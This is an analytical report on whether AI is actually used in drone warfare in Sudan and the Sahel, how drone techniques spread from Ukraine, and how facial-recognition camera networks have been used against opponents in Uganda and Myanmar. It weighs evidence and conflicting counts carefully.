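The essay offers no evidence for either claim. No wreckage, intercepted message or witness suggests that software chose the hospital. The UN mission describes a strike on a kindergarten, then strikes on rescuers and the hospital, which together killed 114 people. Someone who wanted to kill rescuers could have directed these strikes with a camera and a radio link. The essay also dates the attack to December 2024, a year too early, and describes ACLED's 2,200 drone deaths as civilian deaths, although ACLED's counts include fighters.

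An earlier report of a swarm is based on a real attack. Military Africa's *Swarm Drones* (2024) reports that on 8 September 2024 a large number of small, improvised drones attacked soldiers and their allies in El Fasher. The article defines a swarm as drones that work together autonomously, but it reports only that there were many drones in El Fasher. Twenty pilots flying one drone each would look much the same from the ground. The article's passage on AI-enabled swarms describes what such weapons could do in general and does not mention the attack.

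How people choose the targets is clear for most of the drones identified in Sudan:

| Drone | Used by | Made in | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI quadcopters | Both sides | China | A pilot watching live video |
| Mohajer-6 | Army | Iran | A crew on the ground |
| Akinci | Army | Turkey | A crew on the ground |
| FH-95 | RSF | China | A crew on the ground |
| Delta-wing one-way drones | RSF | Not confirmed | Planners who set coordinates |
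| Safrouq | Army | Sudan | Unclear when the target is moving |

The missiles on the larger aircraft are often laser-guided. They home in on a spot of light that the crew keeps on the target, which makes them accurate without any AI. Nathaniel Raymond, the director of the Yale lab, told Arab News that the delta-wing drones need a control station, operators and a satellite link. A drone that flies itself to a chosen point uses an autopilot, but people have still chosen its target.

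The Safrouq is the drone for which it is hardest to tell whether AI is used. A former air force pilot told Sudan Tribune that it could hit fast-moving troop transports, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates cannot do. Either an operator steers it by video until impact or onboard software follows the vehicle, but the pilot did not say which. The Safrouq's resistance to jamming does not show that it uses AI, because better antennas and radios can also provide that resistance.

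The evidence is too thin to rule AI out. An investigator found that the serial numbers had been scratched off parts of one RSF drone, and analysts working from photographs of wreckage can rarely tell what software a drone was running. New models also keep arriving. In June 2026 the Yale lab spotted an advanced drone, once promoted by a state-owned UAE company, at Nyala, according to Sudan Tribune's *Advanced drone linked to UAE state company spotted at Nyala airport* (2026). AI's contribution to drone deaths in Sudan is therefore unproven. Older models had killed large numbers of people well before then, and AI's contribution to those deaths is probably close to zero. Jamming gives both sides a reason to want drones that can find a target without a radio link, and armed groups elsewhere may also adopt them.

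AI has a better documented role in the war's propaganda. Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026) describes how generative AI has changed the information people receive about the conflict. The ACCORD essay also notes that AI has been useful in analyzing the satellite images that UN staff use to document destruction in Khartoum and Darfur.

### How complete weapons reach a poor country

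Sudan shows that a state with little infrastructure can receive complete advanced weapons. The RSF did not need engineers who could design a long-range drone, because foreigners made the drones and Colombian contractors helped to fly and maintain them. The RSF provided an airport, which it had reopened in September 2024, and fighters to defend it. The mission also found that Chinese-made air defence systems in RSF-held areas matched models previously exported to the UAE. In a single strike, a drone built in China can be operated from Darfur and cause harm 1,500 kilometres away on the Red Sea.

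However, Sudan is not a typical poor country. It had an arms industry before the war, and a 2022 assessment cited by Human Rights Watch rated its forces as relatively well equipped for the region. It is also a major gold producer, and several foreign governments care who wins the war. A country without rich backers or gold to sell might wait much longer for drones like these, whereas a fraudster anywhere can get a chatbot without a backer. Sudan is therefore a better guide to how AI will reach armies, as part of equipment that somebody else has built, than to how fast it will reach criminals.

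If a manufacturer added software that recognises vehicles to a drone it already exports, either side in Sudan could use the software without employing any AI specialists. It would also be harder to detect than the drones. The Yale researchers counted 43 aircraft on the ground at Nyala in satellite images, but such images would not show a software update. Even a nationwide embargo might not clearly cover an update, since Human Rights Watch found that the Darfur embargo is unclear about goods with both civilian and military uses.

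## Armed groups' drones in the Sahel and the step to autonomous guidance

Sudan's RSF received complete aircraft from abroad, and foreigners to help fly them. Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, mostly started with small commercial drones and armed the machines themselves. In less than three years they went from dropping two homemade bombs that failed to explode to attacking a military camp with about 25 drones. As far as anyone has shown, people steered these drones, so the Sahel is another proxy case. It is a better guide than Sudan to how a capability reaches groups that have no industry to draw on.

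Four groups fly armed drones in the Sahel and around Lake Chad. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate, is strongest in Mali and Burkina Faso. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist movement, fights in northern Mali. The other two are branches of Islamic State. Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP) attacks mainly in Mali and Niger, and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) fights mainly in north-eastern Nigeria. JNIM and the FLA formalised an alliance in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *JNIM’s Mali Offensive and the Limits of Counterterrorism in the Sahel* (2026).

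### From two failed bombs to 25 drones

The most detailed record of these attacks comes from *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a paper for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. It analyses 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and 3 July 2026. The "AI" in the title refers to the researchers' own use of AI to sort reports of attacks and build a simulation of how different defences would perform.

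JNIM began its drone attacks in September 2023, when it dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded, according to Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. JNIM began using the method in Burkina Faso four months later. The separatists who later formed the FLA launched their first one-way drones in July 2024, against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border.

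Armed groups next adopted first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. ISWAP used them against a Nigerian army base in December 2024, and JNIM flew them over the Burkinabe town of Djibo two months later. By June 2025 the FLA could use them against armoured vehicles.

On 11 March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport, in northern Mali. A Russian air defence system shot down most of the first wave but failed against the second. Satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. Lyammouri and Milnes call the attack a swarm only in the loose sense of a large coordinated launch, because 18 pilots flew the drones.

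Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that training for the attack took about 8,600 hours, or nearly 480 per pilot, and 180 practice drones. These are informed guesses, based on Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions such as heat and dust. If they are roughly right, the FLA may have begun preparing as early as July 2024, which would mean that a group is already training in its next technique when its current one first appears in public.

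They think the groups lack drones more than skill. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked several Malian cities at once and seized parts of Kidal, in the north. The FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes. JNIM's drones mostly drop bombs, so they can return and fly again. The offensive's most prominent victim, Malian defence minister Sadio Camara, died in a suicide car bombing.

### Why the counts differ

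ACLED, the conflict monitor whose figures the previous section used for Sudan, has also counted these attacks. Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained its unpublished figures.

| Count | Groups | Up to | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyammouri and Milnes | All four | 3 July 2026 | 245 |
| ACLED | JNIM | Mid-November 2026 | 187 |
| ACLED | FLA and its predecessors | Mid-November 2026 | 48 |
| ACLED | ISWAP | Mid-November 2026 | 15 |

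ACLED's three rows add up to 250 attacks, close to Lyammouri and Milnes's 245, but they cover four more months. At an even pace, ACLED would have counted about 220 by early July, so Lyammouri and Milnes found at least a tenth more. The gap is wider if attacks became more frequent over time. Adding ISSP's attacks to ACLED's total would narrow it a little.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. In *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, Serwat (2026) wrote that ACLED had recorded 16 ISWAP drone incidents by February, of which only ten were attacks and the rest were surveillance. Lyammouri and Milnes include an ISSP assault on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, although witnesses and analysts disagree about whether the drones there carried explosives. Lyammouri and Milnes also use social media posts by analysts and the FLA, which may include small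 desert attacks that no journalist reported.

ACLED's figures for JNIM are hard to compare over time. In February 2026, the BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reported 69 strikes by JNIM in Mali and Burkina Faso, while Serwat wrote of more than 100 cases of drone violence. By mid-November, ACLED's figure was 187. A rise from 69 to 187 would mean that JNIM made more attacks in nine months than in the previous two and a half years. Revised records or a wider definition probably explain part of the rise, since Lyammouri and Milnes describe the pace of JNIM's attacks up to July as steady.

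They also concluded that JNIM had "stopped advancing", because it had shown no new capability for more than a year. JNIM has since used its existing capabilities more aggressively. In September 2026 its one-way drones hit a drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) reports that later that month JNIM drones opened an ambush near Niono that killed at least four Russians. JNIM had first used one-way drones in April 2025, so the technique was not new.

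### How the skills travel

The commercial market is the broadest source of armed groups' drones. Drones made for farming or filming events are cheap, small and easy to smuggle, and the Institute for Security Studies' *Sahel militants turn civilian drones into deadly weapons* describes borders that Sahelian states cannot control. Nigeria restricts the import and use of commercial drones, but ISWAP still gets them.

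ISWAP may now depend less on smuggling finished drones. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) describes a report by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, which found that the group makes drones in its own workshops without a foreign state's backing. The evidence comes from insurgent informants and intelligence sources, and it is unclear how far the group is building drones rather than fitting explosives to commercial ones.

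ADF Magazine reports that fighters have also used online instructions to turn commercial drones into weapons. This channel is the hardest to measure, because attack records don't show whether someone learned from a video.

Fighters also learn drone warfare from people with experience of it. The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023, about ten months before the separatists' first drone attack. Ukraine wants to hurt the Russian troops who support Mali's government, but its foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish who the trainers were. Goxho (2026) also describes Ukrainian specialists training the FLA. African armies appear to be acquiring Ukrainian know-how too, according to allAfrica (2026).

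UN experts reported that Islamic State sent 13 of its own trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its branches in the region. Defectors from ISWAP told the Institute for Security Studies about at least six trainers, whom they credited with improving the group's tactics in general.

The evidence that allied groups teach each other to use drones is mixed. A video of the Niamey attack shows fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad than in ISSP's territory, and Serwat thinks experienced ISWAP drone operators may have helped. The Institute for Security Studies treats ISWAP's help as fact. In the other alliance, between JNIM and the separatist FLA, Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) argued in *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* that joint operations and former FLA members had probably sped up JNIM's progress. The alliance cannot explain how JNIM's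 drone use began, because JNIM's first strike came ten months before the separatists' first. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether any of the Ukrainian training had reached JNIM.

### How long a technique takes to arrive

Soldiers in Ukraine have used all of the groups' main techniques, so comparing dates gives an estimate of how far behind the Sahel is. The Ukrainian dates below are approximate.

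| Technique | Use in Ukraine | First use by the four groups | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping bombs from commercial quadcopters | Common from spring 2022 | September 2023 | About 1½ years |
| Steering FPV drones into targets | From summer 2022 | December 2024 | About 2½ years |
| Controlling FPV drones through a fibre-optic cable | From spring 2024 | FLA had them by July 2025; suspected attack in April 2026 | 1⅓ to 2 years |

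The lags show no clear trend. The cable technique, which removes the radio signal that a jammer would block, appears to have spread fastest, but only if the lag is measured to when the FLA acquired it and not to its first suspected attack. The FPV lag is shorter if measured from 2023, when these drones became common in Ukraine. The bomb-dropping lag could be much longer, because Islamic State was already dropping grenades from quadcopters when it held territory in Iraq and Syria, years before Russia's full-scale invasion. Overall, a new technique takes roughly one to three years to spread from Ukraine to the Sahel. Lyammouri and Milnes found lags as short as two months between groups within the region.

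These figures measure only the arrival of drones, which are used far less intensively in the Sahel than in Ukraine. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, or about 250 an hour. Most attacks in the Sahel involved between one and three drones, so all 245 attacks together used about as many as Ukraine made in one to three hours.

### Who has been hurt

Most of the victims have been soldiers and members of allied militias. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, 69% of the incidents were strikes on fixed sites such as bases, camps and police posts. ACLED's Héni Nsaibia told the BBC that most of JNIM's strikes had hit the military and its allies, though some hit civilians, including at markets in communities that JNIM saw as siding with the government. ISWAP was known to have hit civilians with a drone only once, in June 2025, when it killed two herders in northern Cameroon. In Sudan,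 by contrast, drones have become the main cause of civilian deaths.

Government aircraft appear to have killed more civilians in Mali than the armed groups' drones have. According to Reuters' *Burkina, Mali troops kill more civilians than jihadists do, data shows* (2026), drone and air strikes on civilians by Mali's armed forces rose from four incidents in 2022 to 66 in 2025, when they killed 155 people. In July 2024, government drones killed at least 50 civilians at a gold mining site in the north. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) presents evidence against the Malian government's claim that its strikes are precise and hit only terrorists. JNIM has also killed large numbers of civilians, including at least 133 at Barsalogho in Burkina Faso in August 2024, but mostly with gunmen on the ground.

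Deaths caused by drones are often impossible to count separately because fighters on motorcycles arrive at about the same time. The Institute for Security Studies reported that Islamic State fighters used one-way drones at Eknewan, in Niger, in May 2025 and killed 64 soldiers. ACLED treats the Niamey attack eight months later as the possible first use of an explosive drone in Niger by Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP), so the two organisations disagree about whether armed drones were used at Eknewan. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, assaults that combine drones with ground fighters make up 16% of attacks on military bases but cause 65% of expected casualties. Because ground fighters contribute to those casualties, better drones would change only part of the toll.

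The defenders have little protection against drones. They used dedicated counter-drone equipment against the attackers in only ten of the 245 incidents. In the simulation, giving soldiers smoke grenades, a cheap way to hide from a drone's camera, cut expected casualties by 17% to 25%. Lyammouri and Milnes found no case of anyone in the region using smoke against a drone.

### What autonomous guidance adds

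The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers it until impact. Hills, low altitude or a jammer can cut the radio link in the last seconds, and the drone then usually misses. Autonomous guidance is software that lets a weapon find, follow or strike a target without a person steering it at that moment. In its simpler form, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the link breaks. More advanced software searches an area for a type of target it has been trained to recognise, such as a tank, and attacks without a person choosing the specific target. The simpler form can use older image-tracking methods, so not all autonomous guidance is AI in the modern sense.

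Lyammouri and Milnes list six drone tactics that the four groups have used, none of which involves autonomous guidance. They describe FLA footage in which operators hit a target again as it moves by "adjusting the lock". They treat this as evidence of the pilots' skill, and although the phrase could suggest tracking software, a skilled pilot can produce the same footage by hand.

In 2025 Milnes and Lyammouri listed "offline artificial intelligence", meaning AI that runs without an internet connection, among the tools that had lowered the barrier to drone warfare. The paper's abstract does not link it to a particular group or attack, and their longer study a year later describes no attack that relied on it. ACLED records 469 armed groups worldwide that used drones in attacks in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year. This count does not show what software the drones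 used.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous drone has hunted people comes from the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya. In March 2021 the panel described how, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

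The panel described what the weapon had been programmed to do, but it published no evidence that a Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode in Libya, and it did not say that one had killed anybody. Two months later, many news reports nevertheless presented the episode as possibly the first time a robot had chosen to kill someone. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's machine learning and image processing. After the reports appeared, its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

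Both accounts could be true. The weapon may be able to strike without a link to its operators even if they used it by hand, and a manufacturer facing bad publicity has a reason to stress human control. The dispute remains unresolved because, as in Sudan, wreckage rarely shows whether a person was in control. Even if the weapon did strike autonomously, this would not be a precedent for insurgents, because Turkey had built it and was supporting the forces in Tripoli.

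### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence that machine guidance is in regular use. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that machine guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, one or two drones can do work that previously took five to ten. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial.

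How much the software improves the hit rate depends heavily on how well pilots do without it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 20% to 40% of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, wrote in June 2025 that 43% of his unit's flights had hit the intended target. Software that raised the rate to 75% would multiply hits by five for a unit that starts at 15%, but by less than two for Jajcay's. Lyammouri and Milnes cite Ukrainian data in which experienced pilots hit two to three times as often as novices.

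These gains would probably be smaller in the Sahel, since much of the benefit in Ukraine comes from overcoming jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes found only one attack in which defenders reportedly used a jammer, and the drones reached their target anyway. Suppose that a group in Mali has 100 one-way drones and, with almost no jamming, hits its targets with 50. Software that raised this to 75 would have the same effect as 50 extra drones. Under heavy jamming, where only 15 would hit, the same software would have the same effect as 400 extra drones. The totals are invented, but they show why groups short of drones have a reason to want the software, and why that reason is weaker when defenders do little jamming.

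### When the step might come

Software that keeps a drone locked on a chosen target was in use in Ukraine by 2024. If it spread as quickly as other techniques have, it would reach the Sahel between 2025 and 2027, so the lack of a confirmed case does not yet show that it is spreading more slowly. It may have arrived unnoticed, because a video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or software steered the final approach.

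Armed groups could move to autonomous guidance sooner because the small computers needed to process video on board keep getting cheaper, and open software for recognising objects is already free to download. The strongest push would probably come from routine jamming by Sahelian armies or their Russian allies, because groups that fly drones by radio would lose many more of them and would have to find another way to guide them.

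So far the FLA appears to counter jamming with fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI and keeps a pilot in control until impact. The groups' pilots are also improving without help from software. Among attacks where Lyammouri and Milnes could judge the operator's skill, the share flown at a basic level fell from 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. A commander with enough good pilots, weakly defended targets and few drones to spare may prefer to spend money on more drones rather than on autonomous guidance.

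The software would also be harder to keep working in the Sahel than in a Ukrainian workshop. Heat and dust wear out equipment, and someone who learned to fly in a month would struggle to diagnose a software fault. Recognition software needs images of its targets, and a model trained on Russian tanks would work poorly in a war fought largely from pickups and motorcycles. A Ukrainian trainer or an allied group could supply working software, as others have taught flying, but someone would still have to adapt it.

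That difficulty would not necessarily protect civilians. Soldiers, insurgents and traders in northern Mali can all drive the same kind of pickup, and software that recognises pickups cannot identify who is inside. A pilot watching video can also mistake traders for fighters, or can attack civilians on purpose, as JNIM's strikes on markets suggest. With the simpler form of guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, so it would mostly make intended attacks more accurate. Software that chose its own targets would put traders and herders at greater risk, and they get the least help from the region's courts and hospitals.

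The clearest evidence that armed groups had moved to autonomous guidance would come from drones that crash or fail to explode. Nigerian forces recovered intact ISWAP drones in December 2024 and March 2026. Examining the electronics of such drones and publishing the results would show whether the group had obtained guidance software, which cannot be determined from ACLED's counts or the groups' own videos.

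## Camera networks and facial recognition in Uganda and Myanmar

Uganda and Myanmar both have street cameras with facial recognition, and the authorities in both countries have used surveillance systems to find and arrest political opponents. These products certainly include AI, whereas nobody has shown that the drones in Sudan and the Sahel do. It is harder to establish how much AI contributed to the arrests. Ugandan police said that cameras helped them find some of the people they arrested after protests in 2020. Officers at Myanmar's checkpoints seem mostly to have looked up travellers' details in a database.

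In both countries the state runs the system, so someone the police misidentify on camera and detain has to appeal to the same government that detained her. A victim of phone fraud can at least ask the police for help.

### From a camera to an arrest

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers, which should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. It compares the list with those of stored photographs and reports a match if two are close enough. The police decide how close they must be. A looser setting misses fewer wanted people but flags more people by mistake.

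In a live search, the software compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. In an invented example, a city's cameras scan a million faces a day, 20 of which belong to people on the list. The software recognises 16 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. Officers then get about 1,000 false alerts and 16 correct ones, so only about one alert in 64 is right. If the software produced a tenth as many false alerts, about six alerts in seven would still be wrong.

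Police can also search for a protester afterwards by comparing her face in a recording with the national identity register. If the register holds 25 million faces and the software wrongly matches her to one stranger in a million, it returns about 25 wrong people as well as the right one, and an investigator has to choose among them. Neither Uganda's police nor Myanmar's military appears to have published error rates for its software.

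The cameras also need electricity and a network connection, and a match is useless unless the stored photograph has a name attached and an officer acts on it. Vendors can supply much of this. Wairagala Wakabi, who runs the East African digital-rights organisation CIPESA, said in an interview for CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that Chinese companies typically sell cameras, software, training and continuing technical support as one package, and that loans from Chinese state-linked banks pay for many of the projects. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes the purchases to price, availability and governments' hope that the technology will make up for missing infrastructure.

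Vendors and banks cannot supply a population's identity records or a competent detective force. Uganda already had the records. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023), the state holds names, photographs and fingerprints that it collected for identity cards and SIM registration. Kenyans complete the same kind of SIM registration to use mobile money.

### What Uganda bought

President Yoweri Museveni ordered street cameras in 2013, after American investigators used recordings to catch bombers in the United States, according to Daily Monitor's *National CCTV command centre connected to power grid*. Two years later, about 500 people, including Chinese diplomats, attended an unveiling at Kampala's city headquarters, according to a London School of Economics blog, LSE (2022). The government bought the system only in 2019, from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million, after gunmen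 on motorcycles killed several prominent Ugandans.

That was more than the combined 2020 budgets of the ministries for information technology and for science ($108 million), according to *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa article in the AI Incident Database.

Published counts of Uganda's cameras conflict. An article by Kisakye on a report from the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness gives 1,800 for Kampala, but Huawei gives the same number for Nairobi, so somebody may have mixed up the two cities. Other accounts put Uganda's network at about 5,000 cameras. President Museveni said in 2020 that it had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators. If each operator works 40 hours a week, about 124 are on duty at any moment, or one for every 40 cameras if there are 5,000. Nobody can watch 40 cameras properly, so the police must rely on software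 alerts or review recordings after a crime.

### The arrests of 2020

In November 2020 Ugandan police arrested two presidential candidates, one of them the singer Robert Kyagulanyi, known as Bobi Wine. More than 50 people died in the protests that followed. Police arrested at least 836 people and confirmed that they had used Huawei's cameras to find some of them. Human Rights Watch reported that the police had confirmed using facial recognition and number plate recognition as well as ordinary footage. It also documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention in the same period.

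This is the best evidence that Uganda has used the system against the opposition, because it comes from the police. But the police had a reason to exaggerate, since the government had recently spent $126 million on the cameras and people who expect a camera to identify them may stay at home. They did not say how many of the 836 they had found with cameras, or how often software had recognised a face before an officer did.

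The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) reported that police had arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with Huawei's facial recognition, whereas the police had referred only to some of those arrested. If, for example, cameras helped with 200 of the arrests, and officers recognised half of those people from ordinary recordings, AI would have contributed to at most 100 arrests, and fewer if informers would have led police to any of the same people.

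The best-known accusation against Huawei concerns encrypted messages rather than cameras. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials read Wine's messages, after which police stopped a concert and arrested him and dozens of supporters. *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), a Reuters story in BusinessLIVE, repeats this account, which Huawei denied. An unnamed Huawei official later told The Observer that the company's work on the cameras had ended once it had installed them. Uganda's government also reportedly used a product from Gamma Group, a company based in Britain, to spy on opponents before the 2016 election.

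### The election of January 2026

Evidence that cameras played a part in the repression around Uganda's election on 15 January 2026 is much thinner. The abuses that rights groups recorded mostly required guns and vehicles. According to Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026), security forces probably killed at least 16 people by unlawful force between 15 and 18 January. In UN Geneva's *Repression and impunity impacting right to participation in leadup to elections*, the UN human rights office described abductions of opposition supporters in unmarked vans, which Ugandans call "drones". In a statement published in Scoop's *Uganda*, UN experts also cited reports of digital surveillance before the vote, but these concerned spyware and hacked phones. Cameras could still have helped the security forces choose whom to abduct without these observers finding out.

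Polling stations also used facial recognition in Uganda's 2026 elections. Officials had to verify every voter's identity with a device that checked fingerprints and used the face as a fallback, according to allAfrica's *Data, Democracy, and Uganda's 2026 Elections*. They sent the devices to 50,739 polling stations. An error there would prevent someone from voting, which is a different harm from a wrongful arrest.

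After the result, Wine posted that security officials had surrounded his home and switched off its electricity and CCTV cameras, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda's President Museveni Declared Winner in Elections Amid Repression* (2026). If his account is right, the officials were worried about cameras they did not control.

### Myanmar's cameras and checkpoints

Myanmar's elected government switched on 335 Huawei cameras in eight townships of the capital, Naypyidaw, on 14 December 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2021). Seven weeks later the army seized power and took over the system. DW's *How Myanmar's junta uses Chinese surveillance technology* (2022) reported that by July 2022 the junta was expanding its use of facial recognition. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar says the military uses cameras in Naypyidaw, Mandalay and Yangon to identify protesters by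 matching their faces with national registration records.

There is more evidence about arrests at checkpoints, where officers use the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS). Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* describes it as a combination of AI, facial recognition and digital identity cards that the military introduced in March 2024. The military claimed that between 7 March and 21 May 2025 police arrested 1,657 "fugitives", about 22 a day, after the system matched their images to its database. No outside body has checked the number, and the military benefits if its opponents believe it.

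Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* describes a simpler system, in which officials at checkpoints checked personal details by hand against a national database, according to its sources. The junta began building the database in 2022 by uploading paper records for what it claimed were 52 million citizens. A bus driver thought the officers had started using tablets in March. A police officer in the Ayeyarwady Region, who had not yet used the tool himself, said colleagues called it the "fugitive arrest machine". Frontier could not confirm who had supplied it, and other news outlets named either Russia or Huawei.

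BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* reports that scanners in Mon State also work from smart cards or registration numbers. These reports make it unsafe to attribute all 1,657 arrests to facial recognition, though they don't disprove the military's account, because some sites may compare faces while others look up numbers. Where an officer types in a number, AI contributes almost nothing to the arrest, because any searchable database would return the same result.

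BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes an official order confirming that PSMS is for catching deserters, fugitives and activists. Mizzima (2026) cites a report that the system lists about 50,000 people. If that figure and the military's arrest figure are both correct, the military caught roughly one in 30 of the people on its list in 11 weeks. Checks became more frequent around the junta's election between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism*, and officers also ordered people to unlock their phones.

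Some people have paid to find out whether they are on the list. One teacher in Yangon had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, a mass refusal by public employees to work for the junta. The teacher paid a broker with official connections 70,000 kyat, about $16, to look up the record. It did not mention the movement, and the teacher could travel without fear. Corruption therefore helps some dissidents avoid arrest, but the local sources in Mon State also described officers extorting money at the checkpoints.

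### Who sells the systems and who pays

The Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network published the broadest study of the trade in March 2026. They found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on cameras, control centres and recognition software for public places, mostly from Chinese companies. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the true total is higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

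Dividing the recorded spending by population gives a very rough idea of how densely each country could afford to watch its people:

| Country | Recorded spending | Per person, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | $456m | $360 |
| Kenya | $219m | $4 |
| Uganda (Huawei purchase only) | $126m | $3 |
| Nigeria | $470m | $2 |

Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so its camera system could cover most of the places they go. Uganda bought cameras mainly for Kampala and other towns, and most Ugandans live in the countryside. Poverty limits exposure to surveillance in Uganda, but it protects villagers more than the city residents who are most likely to join a protest.

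Cameras are probably the smaller part of the surveillance trade. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) estimates that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent at least $1 billion a year on digital surveillance of all kinds. By comparison, the 11 governments in the later study spent $2 billion over several years. The suppliers in the earlier study came from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China, so a policy aimed only at Chinese cameras would miss much of the trade.

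Rules written for the most powerful AI models also don't cover these surveillance tools. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American policy for judging AI's danger by the computing power used in training. The surveillance tools that governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America import need much less of it than a large language model, so they fall below thresholds based on computing power. The paper does not measure the harm these tools do. Company frameworks leave the same gap, because they cover a developer's own frontier models and don't apply to what Huawei sells to a police force.

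### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* reports Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46% after it installed at least 1,800 cameras in Nairobi. Huawei sells the system, and the newspaper gives no dates for the claim and no comparison with places that had no cameras. Crime can fall for many reasons, and recorded crime also falls when fewer people report it.

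In June 2026, Ugandan police said they had recovered 193 of 247 stolen vehicles (78%) and 100 of 138 stolen motorcycles, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026). They credited cameras and a separate vehicle-tracking system, but the figures come without dates or an earlier recovery rate for comparison. The new technology would account for about 45 of the 193 vehicle recoveries if police had previously recovered 60% of stolen vehicles, and for none if they had previously recovered 78%. The figures also don't show whether thefts have fallen.

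Individual cases are more persuasive. In June 2021 four gunmen on motorcycles fired 56 bullets at the car of Katumba Wamala, then Uganda's works minister, wounding him and killing his daughter. He told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that camera footage had helped police trace the men now on trial for the attack, according to *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026) in the state-owned newspaper New Vision. Katumba is a minister praising his own government's police, but he is also a victim with reason to care whether they found the right people. The gunmen had hidden their number plates, so plate recognition could not have identified them at the scene, and Katumba did not say whether facial recognition had.

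The 2026 study found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries. According to ADF Magazine, the study indicates that governments deployed them mainly to monitor activists and stifle political opposition. The magazine is published by the US military's Africa Command and has an interest in criticising Chinese suppliers. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the cameras fail, but governments have spent at least $2 billion on systems that no independent research has shown to work.

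Uganda could have cheaply tested whether its cameras reduced crime. It installed them in Kampala first and in other towns later, so the police could have chosen the next towns by lottery and compared crime there with crime in towns still waiting for cameras. Household surveys would have measured crime better than police records, since people may report more crimes if they think cameras will help solve them.

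### Broken cameras and weak courts

People who think these systems are mostly for show can point to many faults. Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, defended Uganda's cameras before the same committee but admitted that some were not working. In June 2026 allAfrica reported that power cuts, vandalism and roadworks had put cameras out of action, and that there were concerns about having too few detectives for the caseload. According to The Observer, police opened an inquiry before the 2026 election into politicians whose large campaign posters had apparently damaged the fibre-optic cables serving cameras around Kampala.

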